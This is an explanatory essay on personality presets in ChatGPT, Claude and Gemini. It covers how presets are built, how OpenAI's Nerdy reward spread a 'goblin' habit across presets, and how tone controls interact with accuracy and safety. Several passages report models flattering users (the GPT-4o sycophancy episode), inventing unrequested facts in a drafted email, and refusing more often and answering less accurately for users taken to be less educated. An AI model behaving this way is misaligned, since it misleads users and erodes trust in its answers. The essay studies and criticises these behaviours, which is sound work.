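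OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that "a single default can't capture every preference" among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It therefore promised to let users choose from several default personalities.

That promise addressed differences in taste rather than sycophancy. A menu of personalities can serve both people who want brisk answers and people who want chatty ones. But a model that encourages someone's worst impulses is a bad default even if that person enjoys it. If OpenAI trained each personality on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the people who chose it, the company could end up with several sycophantic models instead of one.

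### ChatGPT's personalities

OpenAI introduced the first four personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, with GPT-5 in August 2025. But many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, which it had replaced. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5's default manner warmer. The complaints show that a menu is of limited use to someone who wants a manner it doesn't include, though they don't measure how many people preferred the old manner, since satisfied users had little reason to post.

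When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, it renamed the original four presets to Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. About a month later, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less.

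OpenAI has since removed Nerdy, for reasons described below. The default and the six remaining personalities, combined with four controls that each have three settings, make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. None of them specifies how much the user already knows. The nurse and the child from the vaccine example could both pick Friendly, but to get answers at the right level they would have to describe themselves in their custom instructions or rely on ChatGPT to infer what they know.

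The personality applies to every chat, including existing ones, but not to output such as emails and code, which follow the request instead. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may override the personality's style if the two conflict. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created most of the memories in their sample without an explicit request. A user who chooses Quirky could therefore get sober answers because of a memory they never asked ChatGPT to save.

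### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google rely more on instructions that users write themselves. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* announced three presets, Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create custom styles from a writing sample. In 2026 the company began replacing these styles with *skills*, saved sets of instructions that the user can switch on. According to *Styles are moving to skills*, the three original presets disappear, while Learning, a preset added later, and users' custom styles become skills. Custom styles are off after the move. Once the user enables one, typing a command such as "/concise-pirate-style" applies it to a conversation.

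Users who don't want skills can write instructions for their whole account or, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains, for a single project. Anthropic still offers some presets, and in August 2026 it added a Concise style to Claude Code, its programming tool (Anthropic, 2026).

Google's help centre for Gemini has articles on memory, connected apps and customised responses, but none with a title that mentions ready-made styles. Users can save instructions, such as always giving vegetarian recipes, and Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced that instructions about style, tone and format would also apply in Gmail, Sheets and other programs. Google is also moving users from Gems, customised versions of Gemini, to skills. Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026) found app code suggesting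 that Gems would shut down on 17 November and might be converted to skills automatically.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made styles | Default, six personalities and four controls | Learning as a skill; Concise in Claude Code | No menu among the help topics |
| Written by the user | Custom instructions | Instructions for an account or project; skills | Saved instructions; skills |
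| Learned from the user | Memory | Memory, in entries the user can edit | Past chats and, if connected, other Google apps |

Anthropic extended memory while it was removing presets. Free users got memory in March 2026. In July, separate entries that Claude updates during conversations replaced a daily summary, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Since August, users have been able to edit or delete each entry, and topics such as health or beliefs are left out unless the user includes them. Anthropic says memory is on by default for individual plans and off for organisations.

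Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history, and users choose which apps to connect. It started in the United States and expanded internationally in April, according to Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in April's Gemini Drop* (2026). Most people who use these assistants will therefore get responses adapted to what the assistant infers about them, even if they never open a style menu. Only ChatGPT still also offers a broad set of presets.

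### Four ways to build a preset

The cheapest way to create a preset is to add instructions to the prompt. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, gives four examples. The instructions for an efficient assistant are to leave out greetings, opinions, emojis and closing remarks, and to write replies that are direct, complete and easy to read. A developer can write such a preset in an afternoon and change it the same day. The model has to process the extra text with every request, but because the text is the same for every user, a provider can store and reuse much of that work.

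Models can follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns, as their attention to the opening instructions declines. Repeating the instructions should help, but it adds text.

A developer can instead steer the model's internal activations, the method that the dashboard prototype used to correct a model's estimate of its user. For a warmth preset, the developer collects the lists of numbers, h, that the model produces while writing warm and neutral answers, and computes

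v = (average h for warm answers) − (average h for neutral answers)

While the model writes, the software replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the average activation for warm answers minus the average for neutral ones, and α sets the strength. If the warm average is (3, 1) and the neutral average is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (2, 1) becomes (3, 0.5). This takes almost no extra computation and lets the strength be adjusted continuously, but v includes everything that differed between the two sets of answers. If the warm answers also agreed with the user more often, increasing α will make the model agree more too. A large α can also make the model produce nonsense.

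The third option is an adapter for each preset. In the common low-rank version, training leaves a large table of parameters, W, alone and learns two thin tables whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter covering 128 such tables takes up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. Seven presets would need less than 120 megabytes, while a personal adapter for each of a billion users would need about 17 petabytes.

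Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor, so storage isn't a fundamental barrier even to personal adapters. But presets avoid the data shortage that makes personal adapters overfit, because everyone who picks the Friendly preset can contribute data to the same adapter. Gârbacea expects training to change a model more deeply than a prompt can, which is also a risk when a preset is supposed to change only the assistant's manner.

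Finally, the developer can train the shared model on every preset, with rewards that depend on which one is active. OpenAI did this for the Nerdy preset and also wrote a prompt for it.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | Can it directly change other presets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Extra text in every request | Fades in long conversations | No |
| Steering activations | One stored direction per preset | The direction may carry other traits | No |
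| Separate adapters | One training run and small file per preset | Each needs its own safety and accuracy tests | No |
| Training the shared model | Additional rewards in the main training | Side effects are hard to predict | Yes |

### The goblins

The last row of that table has a well-documented example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and at first nobody was very worried.

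GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

The prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but the training explained more. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

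OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. All the presets share the same parameters, so rewarding a habit in one condition can make it more likely in others. The habit could also spread through the model's own outputs, some of which OpenAI reused as examples in later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

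OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. Although it never offered Nerdy, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the preset, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming tool.

OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, but the matching rise during training and the contents of the training data together make a convincing case for spillover. The habit was mostly harmless and unusually easy to find by counting mentions of goblins. If a reward for friendliness made a model slightly more willing to agree with mistaken users, that tendency might spread in the same way, but a word search wouldn't reveal it.

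Keeping presets in prompts or adapters prevents direct spillover, but a company that trains its next model on responses from all its presets can still pass on the habits of any of them to that model.

### Does a preset change only the style?

OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change what it can do or which safety rules it follows. This describes the design, and OpenAI's help page gives no test results to support it.

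The examples in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* give some reason to doubt that the warmth setting changes only tone. The sample job interview tips with less warmth recommend researching the company and confirming the logistics. The sample with more warmth offers encouragement but leaves out both recommendations. The description of Less includes an instruction to keep the same length and completeness, but the description of More does not.

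In another example, the question is whether ants farm fungi. The Quirky answer adds that they were already doing so in the time of the dinosaurs, a claim that appears in none of the other six answers. The claim is doubtful at best, since genetic studies date the origin of ant farming to about the time of the asteroid impact that wiped out the non-avian dinosaurs, or just after it. One sample per style can't show that Quirky is less accurate in general, but this one does show how a playful style can lead to extra claims that may be wrong.

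OpenAI's guide for developers contains a more practical example. GPT-5.2, using the professional preset, which asks the model to be comprehensive, was asked to announce a travel allowance of $75 a day. It wrote a polished email stating, among other things, that the allowance would replace itemised meal receipts and apply only to overnight trips, though the request had mentioned neither condition.

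Of the four sample prompts in that guide, only the "fact-based" one tells the model not to invent facts or agree with claims that conflict with the evidence. Both instructions would be useful in every preset. If a developer copies these prompts, the assistant's resistance to false claims could depend on which personality the user prefers.

Nobody has yet published a test of how ChatGPT's presets affect factual accuracy. The closest published experiments, by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, used warm prompts. Accuracy fell for some models, and the size of the loss depended on the prompt's wording. Those teams wrote their own prompts, so their results don't carry over directly to the presets. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer who tried the controls for a weekend found that they changed ChatGPT's manner immediately.

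Such a check would be simple. An auditor could test each of the seven personalities on 1,000 questions with known answers, then repeat each question once with a false belief added and once with some distress added, for a total of 21,000 responses. Covering all 567 combinations would take about 1.7 million responses, which is still feasible for a company that answers far more requests than that every day.

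### Choosing compared with inferring

Presets fit people coarsely, and many people never choose one, which can matter more than the coarse fit. Suppose the answer lengths users want are spread evenly from 100 to 400 words. The best single default is 250 words. The developer then offers presets of 150, 250 and 350 words, and everyone who chooses picks the closest.

| Who chooses a preset | Average squared error |
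|---|---|
| Nobody | 7,500 |
| A random quarter of users | 5,833 |
| The quarter who want lengths furthest from the default | 3,438 |
| Everyone | 833 |

Three presets remove almost nine-tenths of the loss if everyone uses them. If only a random quarter of users do, even unlimited presets would leave an error of 5,625, so making the menu easier to find would help more than adding presets. The third row is more encouraging and may be more realistic, because the people the default suits worst have the most reason to look for a setting.

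Inferred adaptation reaches every user without any effort from them. In this example, it would fit users better than presets used by a random quarter of them if its typical (root-mean-square) error were below 76 words, and better than presets used by everyone if the error were below 29 words. Which approach fits people better therefore depends on how accurately the system infers their preferences and how many of them would choose a preset. One of the few public figures on preset use is Nerdy's 2.5 per cent, which is a share of responses rather than users.

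A preset is also easier to trace than the use of personal information, because it appears by name in the settings. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that a label usually shows when Gemini has used saved information, but that the label can be wrong. Google also says that Gemini will try to explain what it took from connected apps, and suggests asking when it doesn't. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, and asks users to report it with a thumbs-down. Users can only report what they notice, and a paragraph the model left out is harder to notice than an irrelevant joke about their hobby.

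Correcting an inference can also take more work than changing a preset. In the version of Personal Intelligence that Google described in March 2026, users who wanted to remove a fact that Gemini had learned from a connected app had to delete every chat that contained it and disconnect the app. Doing only one could leave the fact available. Users could turn the feature off for a single chat, but it came back on in the next one.

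The difference in privacy is just as large. When a user chooses the Efficient preset, OpenAI learns that they like short answers. Users had to turn on face grouping and identify their own face before Gemini could personalise answers from their photos. Some Personal Intelligence features, such as finding a booking in an old email, need personal data, but a company could use a preset to meet a preference for short answers without such data, even for people who have turned memory off.

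Presets do little to protect users who like flattery, since those users can choose the warmest setting. But the company can write the instructions for the Friendly preset so that kindness doesn't require agreement, and it can test the result before anyone selects it. It can't do this when an adaptive model learns to flatter a particular user. A preset loses this advantage if its training also relies on user reactions, as the GPT-4o update's did.

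### Several voices at once

Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several personas side by side, so the user doesn't have to settle on one style. Each persona, such as a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker or a Philosopher, answers the same question from its stated role. The user can change how many appear and how much they differ, and can follow one line of argument without losing the others.

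A single polished answer, whatever its tone, gives the reader little reason to look for what is missing. The proposal addresses this problem, which better presets would not solve, by making the reader compare competing answers. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a handful of voices is about as many as people can follow, drawing on role-playing games in which players typically control three to five characters.

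They also describe how it could go wrong. In one experiment they cite, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated users, so four voices that lean the same way could be worse than one. Users who choose their own panel might pick only critics they find comfortable, and even a good critic may lose its effect once people learn to expect its objections.

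Nobody has tested the full design with users. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots that ask probing questions instead of giving answers. In a study of 94 university students, those who used such a chatbot scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking. But the chatbot used only one voice, so the benefit came from its questions.

The personas would usually share one underlying model, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and agreement among them would be weak evidence that an answer is right. For the nurse who believes that the flu vaccine can cause flu, a panel might even do harm. The Fact Checker would correct her, but a kinder reply from an Optimist could make a settled question look like a debate. The design suits decisions on which reasonable people differ, but it would be tedious for simple factual questions.

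### What users should be able to change

Bounded personalisation goes back to *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023) by Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, which proposed three tiers of control. Governments set limits that apply to every model in their territory, the organisation that provides a model adds its own, and users adjust the model freely within both. That scheme is mainly about who decides. Gârbacea adds a sorting of what they may decide about:

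| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | Tone, format, length, register, level of expertise | The user's preference decides |
| Needs safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations | Adapt only openly, with user control and a way to contest the result |
| Same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that could harm others | No preference changes it |

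Her principle is that behaviour may vary if it mainly affects the user, but must stay fixed if it affects other people. This doesn't fully explain the table, which puts accuracy in the bottom row even though a false answer about someone's own illness may harm only the person who asked. Protecting users from being misled needs a separate justification, such as that people can't give informed consent to an error they don't know about.

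The level of expertise also seems to belong in the top row only when users state it themselves. The audits found that models could refuse more often and answer less accurately when they took users to be less educated, so inferred expertise seems to need the safeguards of the middle row. Gârbacea's own design principles support this, because they let users specify preferences that take precedence over inferred ones. ChatGPT can do the reverse, because a saved memory may override the personality the user chose.

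Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not state falsehoods or deliberately withhold information that would materially alter the user's understanding, unless the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets users ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also stop Claude from suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there is no sign of risk. The constitution is stricter about honesty. Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase it with compassion, but it shouldn't mislead people, even to be kind.

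These rules are easy to apply to emojis but harder to apply when a user is afraid. Suppose a man who is due to have a vaccine tomorrow has chosen the Friendly preset with extra warmth. He writes that he is terrified and wants only reassurance, with no talk of risks. He can choose the tone, but it is unclear whether he can also choose to have the risks left out.

If he is only afraid of needles, the model can do nearly all he asks without saying anything false. It can tell him that serious reactions are very rare and that clinic staff know how to treat them, and it can suggest ways to get through the injection. It doesn't need to list the side effects.

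But if he struggled to breathe after his last dose, the same answer could be dangerous. The model should tell him to speak to the clinic about that reaction before he has another dose, even though he asked not to hear about risks. It can do so gently. Under Gârbacea's table, this counts as safety-critical information, and a company whose rules let him waive it would be putting his request ahead of his safety.

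The model may not know which of these men it is talking to. It would find out by asking whether he has ever reacted badly to a vaccine. The question departs slightly from his instructions, but the intrusion is small compared with the possible harm. Inferring the answer from his tone would be much worse, since both men sound frightened.

The case is different for a patient who has already decided on cancer treatment and doesn't want to hear survival rates, because no immediate decision depends on them. Many doctors would respect that wish. The model can leave the rates out under any of these rules, but it can't promise recovery under Gârbacea's or Anthropic's. OpenAI's default also rules out a false promise, though it is less clear what the model should do if the patient explicitly asks for comforting words, true or not.

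The cases differ in whether the missing fact could change what the person does next. Anthropic's Concise style for Claude Code makes a similar distinction in a less emotional setting. It drops introductions and commentary but keeps the full content of error reports, security warnings and requests to confirm destructive actions. A style for patients could work the same way, with a list of warnings that are always included, however warm or brief the response is.

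The assistant also shouldn't apply the request for reassurance beyond the occasion that prompted it. The request was harmless the night before an injection, but if the assistant saved "User wants reassurance and no talk of risks" as a memory, it could shape the answer when the same man asks about chest pain months later.
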